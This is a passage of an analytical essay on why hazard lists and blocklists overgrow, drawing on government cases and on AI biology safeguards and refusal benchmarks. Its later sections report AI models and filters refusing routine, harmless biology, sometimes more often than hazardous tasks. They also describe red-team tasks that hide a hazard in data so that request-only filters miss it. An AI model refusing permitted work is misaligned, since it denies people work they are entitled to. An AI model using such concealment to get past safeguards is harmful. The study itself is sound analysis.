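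### What the select agent rules blocked

One of the few counts of blocked research comes from the same American programme. Some experiments on select agents need special permission because they could make the organism more dangerous or harder to treat. *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015) reports that between 2006 and 2013 scientists asked the programme to review 618 proposals that might fall into this group. Reviewers decided that 91 did, approved 31 of those because the safety measures were good enough, and refused the other 60.

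All 60 refused proposals would have given a dangerous organism resistance to drugs, which is very different from asking how saponin opens a cell. Some may still have been worth doing, since a resistant strain can help researchers test new drugs, but the count of refusals doesn't show how many. It also leaves out scientists who never applied because they expected a refusal.

Reviewers left 85% of the proposals outside the definition, though they might have stretched it as far as they could if they had cared only about avoiding misses. They had limited room to stretch it, because the definition is public and specific. Although the programme has every reason to fear a miss, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright complained that the definition covers only two categories and leaves most pathogen research without review.

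The scientists had more reason to be cautious than the reviewers did. The programme found four violations of the rules on restricted experiments, and two led to fines of between $40,000 and $1 million. A laboratory that is unsure whether an experiment needs permission can avoid the risk of a fine by asking, which may be why so many proposals turned out not to need permission.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) examined whether the rules had reduced published research. It compared the number of papers per $1 million of research funding before and after 2002, when the law on select agents became much stricter. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover, as a comparison. The table gives the figures as Morse summarizes them, and the size of each fall calculated from those figures.

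| Organism | Select agent rules apply? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Research became more expensive for the unregulated bacterium too, so the rules cannot explain the whole fall. Dividing by that bacterium's 1.5-fold fall leaves a fall of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even these remaining falls may have other causes. Funding for this research rose sharply after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and a sudden increase can pay for slower or weaker projects. Morse adds that Dias and colleagues did not account for what kind of research the money bought, or for the rising cost of laboratory animals and of animal experiments under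 high containment.

Morse is not a neutral critic, because he worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the programme, and co-chaired the committee that designed the framework for its first rules. But his objections are sound, and The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, goes further than the figures support. The number of papers and the number of scientists entering the field both rose after 2002, although many of those scientists did not stay.

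The scientists who work under these rules mostly accept them. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these organisms. In earlier surveys, about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Evidently, people can want a list even if they resent the burden it creates. Dias and colleagues could not say how much research the rules had prevented, even with funding records, publication counts and an unregulated organism for comparison, so nobody could use their results to blame a particular official for a particular entry.

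### Other explanations for too much secrecy

Even if secrecy is excessive and blame is unequal, one need not cause the other. Goitein gave the Senate eight reasons why officials overclassify, putting a culture of secrecy "first and foremost" and fear of punishment last. The order may not mean much, since her third reason, that no official wants to have released the information behind the next terrorist attack, also concerns blame. Earlier in the same statement, she called the unequal penalties perhaps the most notable incentive to overclassify.

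People who have worked with secrets disagree about the main reason for classification. Rodney McDaniel, a national security official under Ronald Reagan, thought that agencies protecting their turf might account for 90% of it. Erwin Griswold, who argued for the government in the Pentagon Papers case, believed the main concern was avoiding embarrassment. These were impressions, but there are examples of both motives. Former intelligence officers said that the CIA had raised the classification of some information to keep it from another agency's staff. In 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered that documents on radiation experiments with human subjects be kept secret if they might provoke public disapproval or lawsuits.

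Convenience may also explain why officials classify so much. Former Pentagon officials admitted that under tight deadlines they had classified nearly everything they wrote before a decision. Many government computer systems offer a default classification level in a menu, so an official can classify a document in a few clicks without thinking. In both cases, the official faces no personal consequences for classifying the document.

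The explanations predict different patterns of excess, and different cures.

| Explanation | What the list would wrongly include | What should shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal blame | Borderline topics, especially any that resemble a recent scandal | Less blame for honest misses, or more for overblocking |
| Turf | Information that a rival wants | Less to gain from keeping rivals out |
| Concealment | Information that embarrasses whoever controls the list | Control by someone with nothing to hide |
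| Time pressure | All sorts of topics, especially in busy periods | More staff or later deadlines |
| Ease of listing | All sorts of topics, including plainly harmless ones | More work for each entry, such as a written reason |

By this standard, the most absurd examples are poor evidence for the blame argument. Nobody had reason to fear releasing a museum article about sharks. In 2006 an American diplomat classified a description of a wedding in Dagestan, and that looks more like habit than fear. The saponin refusal could be similar, since a classifier can block a question that no reviewer worried about. Better evidence would be a list with too many topics that a sensible person could hesitate over.

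Turf and concealment probably matter less for a biology list than for government files, since a company has little to gain from hiding how a plant compound affects a cell membrane. Time pressure and ease apply more directly, because adding a term to a filter takes seconds, while checking whether it belongs can take an expert hours.

Haste also works together with blame. Haste alone should lead to too little secrecy as well as too much, but Goitein and Shapiro argue that busy officials default to classifying because they are far more likely to get into trouble for failing to classify something than for classifying it needlessly. Culture is also hard to separate from blame, because new staff copy the habits of colleagues who may have learned them after someone got into trouble years before. The habit could then outlast the penalty that started it, and changing the penalty would have little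 effect at first.

A change in incentives can show why officials overclassify, if little else changes at the same time. During the last year that The Bulwark's contributor, a former intelligence officer, spent in Afghanistan, the agency there rated its deployed staff on writing reports at the lowest possible classification, so that allies could read them. The officer deliberately did so. This shows that officials can choose lower classifications when rewarded for it. It does not show that they had overclassified out of fear, because the same reward would also give a busy or thoughtless person a reason to take more care.

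An AI developer could run a cleaner test by giving two groups of reviewers the same topics and the same amount of time. It would tell one group that managers would later examine only their misses, and the other that managers would examine both misses and false alarms. If the lists were similar, the developer should look for another cause. If the first group's list were much longer, unequal blame would be the likely reason, though the test could not show which list was right.

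### When overblocking has a price

Most of the evidence for unequal blame comes from government agencies, which differ from companies most plainly in having no customers to lose. A Pentagon official can classify a harmless report without driving customers away, but a company that refuses a harmless question may lose some. If sales fall, its managers have a reason to press for a shorter hazard list, and they control the reviewers' pay and promotion.

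The strength of that pressure depends on whether customers notice the restriction and have a better alternative. If every leading company blocks the same topics, customers gain little by leaving. Biologists may be too small a share of a company's customers for managers to worry about losing them. A separate safety team may never feel the pressure if its managers judge it only on what gets through the safeguards.

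Lost sales also understate the harm of refusing a legitimate request. If a model's answer would have sped up a vaccine, patients would have received most of the benefit, while the company would have earned only the price of the answer. But a company also does not bear the full harm when its safeguards miss a dangerous request. It cannot lose more than it is worth, however many people an epidemic kills, and investigators might never connect the epidemic to its model.

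In the earlier invented example, a miss did 990 units of harm and overblocking did 10, so the right threshold was 1%. Suppose the company bears 2 of the 10 units through lost sales. If it also expects to bear half the harm from a miss, or 495 units, its threshold is 2/497, or about 0.4%, and its list is too broad. If it expects to bear only a twentieth, or 49.5 units, its threshold is 2/51.5, or about 3.9%, and its list is too narrow. So a company can punish its reviewers for misses and still restrict too little, because it expects to bear so little of the harm. This is most likely for the largest catastrophes, where the gap between the company's loss and everyone else's is widest.

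People who benefit from a restricted product can also put pressure on a regulator that delays it, as AIDS activists did in the United States. In October 1988, members of ACT UP blockaded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental treatments. The same month, the agency announced quicker procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. In 1992 it began to approve some drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit, such as changes in a blood test, before trials had shown that patients lived longer. Drug companies and the Reagan administration had also wanted faster approvals, so these changes were not due to the activists alone.

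They did change who could be blamed for what. Many of them were dying, or had friends who were, and they knew which drugs they wanted and which agency was holding them up. In Weaver's terms, they turned an unrealized gain into a visible loss. They also learned enough about clinical trials to win seats on the committees that planned them. Blocked biologists cannot tell which entry stopped them, so they have no equally specific target.

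Scientists have influenced a hazard list when it was public. In 1996, when the US government published its draft rules on select agents, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments. Morse reports that the final rule included many suggestions from scientists. A company with a confidential list can consult experts it chooses, as Anthropic did, but other biologists can't see a draft and object to it.

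## The ratchet: why entries are added more readily than removed, and what secrecy contributes

Fear of blame may widen a hazard list once, but the list keeps growing only if reviewers add entries faster than they remove them. This pattern is usually called a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

The ratchet might start when a model releases a dangerous answer, or nearly does. The developer asks its reviewers what else they have missed, and they add the topic and several similar ones to the hazard list, since nobody wants to explain a second miss of the same kind. A year later, one of the new entries turns out to block ordinary research. A reviewer has to sign for its removal. Nothing happens to them if they leave it on the list, but if they remove it and someone then misuses the topic, there is a record of who removed it and when.

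When a topic is missing from the list because nobody thought of it, everyone who overlooked it shares the blame, but a reviewer who removed it would be blamed alone. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who lists topics at a 0.05% probability of misuse, would receive twice as much blame for a miss if they had removed the topic themselves. They would then remove only topics below about 0.025%. They would not add a topic at 0.04%, but they would keep it if it were already listed.

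Blocked biologists might push for entries to be removed, but secrecy keeps them from knowing which entry to contest. Secrecy can also hamper later reviewers. If nobody recorded why a topic was dangerous, perhaps because the reason was itself sensitive, a new reviewer cannot tell whether the reason still holds, and it is safest to assume it does.

### Additions and removals

Suppose that reviewers add *a* entries each year and remove a share *r* of those already on the list. If the list has L entries now, a year later it has

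L − rL + a.

If a is the number of entries added each year and r is the fraction of the list removed each year, the list stops growing at a length of a/r, where removals equal additions. With 50 additions a year and no removals, the list reaches 500 entries in ten years and keeps growing. If reviewers remove 10% a year, it reaches about 326 entries in ten years and levels off at 500. Even a modest rate of removal therefore limits the list's length, however easily entries are added. The list grows permanently only if removals fail, so evidence that reviewers add entries freely is not enough to show that there is a ratchet.

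A list can keep growing even if a team regularly removes entries. Removing 10% of the list each year takes more work as the list gets longer, but a small team may have time to reconsider only a fixed number of entries. If 50 entries are added each year and the team removes 20, the list grows by 30 a year indefinitely.

| Removals, with 50 additions a year | Length after 10 years | Length after 30 years | Ceiling |
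|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,500 | None |
| 20 entries a year | 300 | 900 | None |
| 5% of the list a year | 401 | 785 | 1,000 |
| 10% of the list a year | 326 | 479 | 500 |

The model also distinguishes a one-time burst of additions after an incident from a lasting drop in removals. Suppose a scandal leads reviewers to add 200 extra entries to a list that has settled at 500. If they still remove 10% of entries a year, fewer than half of the extra entries are left after seven years. But if the scandal also makes them nervous enough to remove only 5% a year, the list eventually settles at 1,000 entries, even with no increase in the usual rate of additions.

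A hazard list can grow for good reason, since new dangers can appear while the old ones remain. To show that a list has ratcheted, a critic needs evidence that entries stay on it after the reasons for them no longer apply.

### The US terrorist watchlist

The US government's terrorist watchlist covers people instead of topics, but the officials who maintain it can make the same two errors, and they also keep its contents secret. In a widely publicized near miss on 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned American diplomats about him five weeks earlier. His name was already in a database that feeds the watchlist, but officials had decided that the evidence against him did not meet the standard for listing.

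After the attempt, agencies reviewed people already in their databases and moved some of them onto stricter lists, according to *Terrorist Watchlist* (2012) by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress. The number of US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List, which bars people from boarding aircraft, more than doubled. The number on the Selectee List, which only subjects people to extra screening, rose by about 10%. A government spokesman quoted in HuffPost's *No-Fly List Maintained By FBI Includes Double The U.S. Citizens Since 2009* put the whole No Fly List at 20,000 people, twice its size before the attempt.

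Some of this growth was probably a sensible correction. Official inquiries concluded that agencies had enough information to uncover the plot, and that some may have applied the listing standard too rigidly. When a standard has let a bomber through, officials ought to look again at other people who fell just short of it. They had learned more about how they could miss a threat, even though the threat itself had not doubled in a few months.

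The rules changed more than the failure called for, though. CBS News reported that a person no longer had to pose a threat to aviation to be put on the No Fly List; a broader threat to security was enough. Agencies had missed Abdulmutallab mainly because they had not put their scattered reports together, which a broader No Fly standard could not fix.

The surge partly resembles the single burst of additions in the model. MPR News' *US No-Fly list doubles in 1 year* (2012) reports that officials expected growth to slow once agencies had finished reviewing their files. But additions also take up staff time. By May 2010 nominations were arriving faster than the National Counterterrorism Center could process them, and the center did not clear most of the backlog until October 2011. Staff who are behind on additions are unlikely to look for names to remove.

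GAO also found that nobody was responsible for routinely assessing how the new listing guidance affected the agencies that used it, or how the extra screening affected travellers. Officials did hold back in one area, airline passenger screening, where they could see the effects because a passenger mistaken for a terrorist is there in person and likely to complain. The screening agency did not check passengers against the whole watchlist, because some entries contain only partial details and would match too many innocent people.

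*The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), an audit by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published seven months before the attempted bombing, provides evidence on removals. When the FBI closed a terrorism investigation, its policy generally required the agent in charge to submit a form to remove the person from the watchlist. In the closed cases that the auditors examined, the FBI removed the name late in 72% and never removed it in 8%. One person stayed on the list for nearly five years after the case closed.

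The same agents were also bad at adding names, so these figures are weaker evidence of a ratchet than they seem. In 15% of the investigations sampled, agents had failed to nominate someone as policy required, and 78% of first nominations missed the FBI's deadlines. The excuses for late removals, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *FBI terrorist watch list errors cited*, do not suggest fear either. One agent thought he must have forgotten the form, and another had assumed that her two subjects were off the list before she took over their cases.

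A later audit is better evidence. By 2014, according to Courthouse News, the inspector general could find no subject of a terrorism investigation whom the FBI had failed to nominate, but removals still took about 78 days, compared with an average delay of about two months in the 2009 audit. The two audits may not have measured delay in the same way, but removals had clearly not improved as additions had. In the five years between the audits, a bomber had nearly brought down an airliner. This is the pattern a ratchet would produce. Managers pressing harder to prevent missed nominations than to speed up removals would be enough to cause it, even if no agent was afraid to remove a name.

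The 2009 audit also shows where removals failed most. Since 2005 the FBI had processed just over 9,300 nominations linked to newly opened investigations. It processed 8,130 removals in the three financial years from 2006 to 2008, so removals may nearly have kept pace for names added by the standard route. But the auditors estimated that another 62,000 nominations had bypassed that route, and the FBI had no procedure for removing some of these names. Many nominations from one FBI division came with little or no explanation of why the person was a suspect, so an official reviewing them later would have had little or no basis for deciding whether to remove them.

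Over the longer run, failure to remove names cannot explain all of the growth. Officials estimated that the watchlist held about 400,000 people in September 2008. By late 2023 it held about 2 million, nearly twice as many as six years earlier, according to CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*. With constant additions and no removals, the list would have grown by the same amount each year. Instead, if the two totals are comparable, it grew by roughly 600,000 people in nine years and then by almost a million in six, so agencies must have been adding names faster. CBS found that they had also expanded the kinds of people they listed, but a worse threat or more information from allies could have contributed too, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

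Counting removals would not show whether a list is well kept, because a high rate of removal could also mean that the list was badly compiled. Just Security notes that the removals a government oversight board disclosed may mean that officials received new information, or that many entries were wrong to begin with.

### Care applications after the death of Peter Connelly

Child protection in England had a similar shock, without the secrecy. A council that believes a child is suffering serious harm can apply to a family court for a care order, which gives the council parental responsibility. The parents know about the application and can contest it. A surge of applications after a scandal therefore shows that blame can increase additions even when the people affected can object.

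Peter Connelly, whom newspapers called "Baby P", died in the London borough of Haringey in August 2007, aged 17 months. Social workers, doctors and police had been in contact with the family while adults in his home were abusing him. The case became public in November 2008, and within weeks the government minister responsible for children removed the head of Haringey's children's services. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the minister had acted unlawfully, but by then other councils had seen that officials could lose their jobs over a missed case of abuse.

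The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P* reports that councils in England made 367 applications in June 2008, 592 in November, 716 in December and 739 in March 2009, the highest monthly total since 2001.

Part of this rise came too early for the scandal to have caused it. Researchers at NFER, an educational research foundation, found that applications had dipped earlier in 2008 and were already recovering between July and September. Figures in CYP Now imply a total of 496 in October. More than a third of the increase between June and December therefore came before the publicity. New court rules in April 2008 had required councils to prepare cases more thoroughly, which may have delayed applications until the autumn. Community Care reported that the head of Cafcass, which represents children in family courts, also pointed to these rules and to a 40% increase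 in child protection referrals in some areas.

Catching up cannot explain the later increases. Councils made 6,488 care applications in the year to March 2009, 8,832 in the next year and 10,218 in the year to March 2012. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* quotes a later Cafcass statement that attributes the continuing rise to changes in thresholds or policy rather than to a growing number of children.

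If councils were applying for orders because they feared blame, more of their applications should have been unnecessary. Guy, Blessington and Green (2012) tested this for Cafcass in *Three weeks in November... three years on*. They asked guardians, the experienced social workers whom Cafcass appoints to represent each child's interests in court, about applications made in November 2008 and November 2011. The table compares the guardians' answers for the two months.

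| Guardian's view of the timing | Applications in November 2008 | Applications in November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| About right | 53.7% | 67.1% |
| Too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |

In 2011 the guardians also judged that 85.4% of applications had been the only viable option. On these figures, councils had been too slow to act before the scandal, and the pressure afterwards moved them closer to the right threshold. Likewise, a sudden rise in list entries after a missed hazard may correct an old error rather than create a new one.

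The guardians are not ideal judges, because they had worked through the same scandal as the social workers whose decisions they assessed, and they saw only the families whom councils took to court. The first survey was also small, with replies from only about a fifth of those invited, and its 2.4% represents two cases. Some guardians did say that councils were unwilling to manage risk without a court because they feared public criticism. Of the 121 who suggested reasons for the increase, 58 mentioned Peter Connelly, while others pointed to a better understanding of neglect or a shortage of services that might have kept families together.

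Councils also reacted differently to the same news, so publicity about a miss evidently did not determine what every organization did. Fourteen of the 152 councils made fewer applications per 10,000 children in 2011–12 than in 2007–08.

Councils may have erred less because critics attack them from both sides. Masson's *Caring about care proceedings* sets two headlines from November 2008 side by side. One warned that a fall in the number of children taken into care had left some unprotected, and the other, three days later, reported a sharp rise in applications. Parents whose children are taken into care are also visible victims with lawyers, unlike biologists whose work is blocked. Care orders end when a child turns 18, so the number in force would not grow for ever even if a council never revisited its decisions. An entry on a hazard list has no expiry date unless somebody sets one.

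### What became visible when blocklists leaked

Confidential lists of websites resemble hazard lists more closely, because they restrict information and few people can inspect them. Australia's communications regulator kept one and supplied it to the makers of filtering software. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published what it claimed was the regulator's list, containing 2,395 addresses. Ministers had made child abuse their main argument for a compulsory national filter, but Australian journalists reported that about half the addresses had no connection with it. They found poker sites, Wikipedia pages, and the websites of a tour operator and a Queensland dentist.

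The regulator denied that this was its list. It admitted that the two lists shared some addresses, but its own had only 1,061 entries on that date, so the estimate of one half may not apply to the regulator's list. The estimate also depends on which purpose the list was meant to serve. Australian law covered some adult material as well as images of abuse, so a pornographic site could fall within the purpose that Parliament had approved but outside the one that ministers advertised.

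The dentist's case is a clearer example of a ratchet. The minister in charge, Stephen Conroy, said criminals had once hijacked the dentist's website and put offending material on it. If so, the entry was correct when it was added and became wrong when the dentist recovered the site. He could hardly appeal against a listing nobody had told him about.

Denmark's police kept a blocklist meant only for child abuse sites. In 2010 AK Zensur, a German group that campaigned against web blocking, checked 167 of the listed sites and found only three that still carried such material. Many of the others had gone offline. The group had an interest in finding errors, and its check could not show what the sites had contained when the police listed them. But if most had carried abuse material then, the police had failed to remove them from the list once it was gone.

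Entries on a biology list should need removing less often than entries on a list of websites, because websites vanish or change hands within months, while a dangerous virus stays dangerous. Biology entries can still go out of date if a topic turns out to be less useful to an attacker than specialists had feared, or if its information becomes easy to find elsewhere.

### Lists that shrank

The US Select Agent List, which is public, has lost entries as well as gained them. A 2002 law requires the responsible agencies to review it at least every two years, and they invite public comment before changing it. In 2012 they removed the fungi that cause valley fever, along with the herpes B virus, and added the SARS virus and two viruses that cause haemorrhagic fever. In December 2024 they issued a rule removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that people can catch from livestock. They had proposed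 the same change in 2016 but put off the decision, so an entry can stay on even a public list with legally required reviews for years after the agencies first propose removing it.

The same list may also be too narrow. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, argue that it leaves out the biggest danger, engineered pathogens that do not exist yet, because the government built the programme largely in reaction to past terrorist incidents. Reformers have proposed that officials assess the risk of each piece of research instead of relying on a fixed list, but the government has not adopted the idea. Anderson-Samways and Acharya do not know why, but suggest that officials may fear liability if their own assessment proves wrong. If so, fear of blame would be keeping the list from expanding, because officials can defend following a list more easily than using their own judgement.

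The US government's secrecy system is a second case. Classification guides tell officials what they may classify, and in 2009 President Obama ordered every agency with the power to classify to review its guides. *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (Lin, 2014) reports that by the time the agencies finished in June 2012, they had examined 3,103 guides and cancelled or consolidated 869, or 28%.

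This figure probably overstates how much secrecy they removed, since an agency can merge two guides into one without releasing any facts. Decisions to create new secrets are a better measure. These fell by 20% between the 2012 and 2013 financial years, which the office that oversees classification attributed partly to the review. However, officials make hundreds of times as many decisions to repeat an existing secret in another document, and the fall in new secrets does not show that those declined.

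The table compares these two lists with the watchlist, to see which conditions went with removals.

| List | Could the public read it? | Who required a review? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Yes | Congress, every two years | Some agents came off and others went on |
| Classification guides | Often not | The president | Agencies cancelled or merged 869 of 3,103 |
| Terrorist watchlist | No | FBI policy, when a case closed, with no removal procedure for some entries | It grew about fivefold from 2008 to 2023 |

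Agencies cut back guides that the public often could not read, so openness cannot have been essential. Both lists that lost entries had a full review ordered by someone senior to the reviewers. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the review from that of the leadership behind it. A public timetable is not always necessary either, since Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block within months while keeping the rules confidential.

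Lin also cites Steven Aftergood, a long-standing critic of government secrecy, who looked for what successful efforts to reduce it had in common and concluded that someone other than the original classifier had reconsidered the decision. For instance, an appeals panel drawn from several agencies has released at least part of the information in a clear majority of the disputes it has reviewed, although the classifying agency had refused in every one. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the panel's record is weak evidence about secrets in general. But its members had the same documents as the agency and no earlier decision of their own to defend.

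Scheduled reviews can make removing an entry less risky for the reviewer. Without them, anyone who proposes a removal has to explain why they are disturbing an arrangement that nobody had questioned. When every entry must be reviewed on a set date, someone also has to sign off on keeping it. The number of entries under review grows with the list, so removals are more likely to keep up with additions. The effect disappears if reviewers renew everything, as frightened or busy ones might.

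An expiry date would go further, because an entry would lapse unless somebody argued for keeping it. But FBI agents left names on the watchlist largely because they forgot forms or made mistaken assumptions, and under automatic expiry the same carelessness would remove dangerous entries. That might be tolerable for a list of websites, but restrictions on the few biological topics where a single miss could be catastrophic should stay in place when someone forgets a form.

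## AI biology safeguards in 2025 and 2026 as a test of the argument

Anthropic's biology restrictions went from narrow to very broad, then partly back, in about a year and a half. They match the blame argument more closely than any government watchlist does, because company staff write confidential rules about biology and customers are subject to them. When the company tightened its safeguards in 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted it as wanting to "narrowly target the most pernicious" kinds of misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked.

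### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic chose the broad block expecting it to frustrate people with harmless questions. It had found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give someone planning a biological weapon significant help unavailable elsewhere. The company also had trouble telling good uses from bad. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash, and a request for help with similar work could come from someone developing a drug or someone planning a poisoning. Anthropic accepted many false positives because misuse might be catastrophic.

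The block was broad partly because of the danger and partly because of timing. The classifier could not yet separate everyday biology from dangerous work precisely enough, and Anthropic did not want to delay Fable 5 by the weeks or months needed to improve it. Most customers use the model for other things, such as programming. The burden of the early release fell on people with biology questions.

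Users whose questions were blocked lost less than they would have from an outright refusal, because the system passed their questions to a weaker model. In the earlier invented example, blocking a harmless topic caused 10 units of harm and the right listing threshold was 1%. If the weaker model's answer keeps nine tenths of the value and gives an attacker no useful help, blocking causes only 1 unit of harm, and the threshold drops to about 0.1%. Even a reviewer with no fear of blame should block more when a fallback exists. Professional biologists benefit less from the fallback, since they may want Fable 5 for the work that the weaker model does badly.

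*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the anonymous user seconds0, ran 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test through Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered all 120. The evidence is weak because the user took only the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and ran them through one program at one time. The most striking result, that school biology was blocked more often than virology, rests on four questions, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But one of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, and it is hard to see how that could be dangerous.

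### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, retrained the classifier on new examples, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. In the company's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Anthropic explains the change with a diagram that arranges requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier's boundary is a point on that line, and every request on the harmful side goes to the weaker model. Between the boundary and the dual-use requests is a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that Anthropic blocks anyway. At launch this margin included a wide range of ordinary biology. In August the company moved the boundary towards the harmful end, which shrank the margin without unblocking any dual-use research.

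After the update, Fable 5 could more often help people interpret test results, understand symptoms or study biology, and it could help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the mix of requests in the tests stayed the same, Anthropic was willing two months later to let Fable 5 answer about 85 of every 100 requests that the first classifier had diverted. By the company's own later standard, the first classifier overblocked heavily. But the launch list was overbroad only if it covered more than a reviewer who bore the consequences of both wrongly answering and wrongly blocking requests would have chosen in June, with the classifier available then, and this figure doesn't show that.

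Anthropic has also described the 85% fall in two ways. In August, the figure referred to all biology fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, it refers to how often the safeguards stop harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which could be true even if nothing had changed for researchers. Neither announcement gives the number of dangerous requests the new classifier lets through, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from a more accurate classifier or from accepting more risk.

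### Verified scientists and everyone else

Anthropic's solution for professionals is to check who they are. The company had already exempted some users from its classifiers after its staff manually checked that their organizations were legitimate and kept information secure. The Life Sciences Verification Program expands this vetting. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The company developed the biology programme with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. So far only American organizations have access to Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic plans to extend access.

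The company's own research suggests how much the other scientists are missing. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes work typical of early drug development, which staff did with a combination of Mythos and Opus models while the most capable model blocked such tasks for customers. Anthropic later asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that would attach to 12 chosen targets. Two outside organizations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical in the field. People outside the programme can still use Opus, but a laboratory that needs several rounds of design to find a working protein could lose far more than an afternoon.

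Verification lets a developer keep a broad hazard list for the public while exempting some of the people it obstructs most. Scientists who don't get verified tend to be foreign, unaffiliated or at small institutions, and their complaints are also the easiest for a company to ignore.

Anthropic's next general model, Opus 5.5, seems to have become stricter. It refused the saponin question that Opus 5 had answered, and a notice told users that it had stronger safeguards because it was more capable. In the post on bede.im, Constantinides calls this an apparent step backwards after an improvement. His evidence for Opus 5.5 is a single prompt, and he had found Claude's safeguards erratic before. In one week, Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is (a short stretch of DNA of a fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. Fear of blame would make a reviewer block both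 topics, or at least the viruses, so blocking only the harmless k-mer question looks like a classifier's mistake.

### Tests by outsiders

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Agents are models connected to software that lets them open files and run programs. The researchers wrote 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that looked like research but concealed a biosecurity hazard. They ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and software. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but did not include Fable 5. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

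Most of these refusals came from filters that the companies run separately from the model. OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (the correlation was 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues infer from this that the filters react mainly to wording. For example, one routine task asks for small proteins that would attach to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, and the word "toxin" may be enough to trigger a filter.

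The poor results on red-team tasks are partly due to the test's design. Wintermute and colleagues avoided obvious warning words in those tasks and placed the hazard in data that the agent had to analyse, so a filter that checks only the request was bound to miss it. They do not claim that the routine tasks are perfectly safe, only that scientists have published similar work. The organizations behind the test, LatchBio and American Wetware, also have a stake in the result. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, calls his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering "one of frustration".

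Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%, a gain the researchers call preliminary. In one set-up, however, GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine tasks rose to 20%. Asking a model to look for danger seems to have made it more cautious about both hazardous and routine tasks.

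SecureBio's test had milder results. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 questions that models should refuse for ordinary users and 144 harmless questions that they should always answer, asking each model every question ten times. Refusal rates for the first group ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing 23.7% of them and Opus 4.7 refusing 21.3%.

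These two tests differ partly because their makers disagree about which questions a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues consider detailed questions about general methods of engineering viruses suitable only for verified researchers. If a model refuses such a question from an unverified working virologist, their test counts the refusal as correct. Wintermute and colleagues would count the refusal of a similar published task against the model's usefulness.

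A third group kept the task the same and changed only the organism. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design requests in three versions each. The first was about a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a fairly dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most dangerous organisms. In May 2026 they sent each of the 141 requests five times to each of 19 models. The table shows their results for three models alongside SecureBio's from about the same time.

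| Model | BioTIER: harmless questions refused | BioTIER: dangerous questions refused | RefusalBench: harmless requests refused | RefusalBench: riskiest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 96% | 77% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 67% | 58% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 80% | 3% | 82% |

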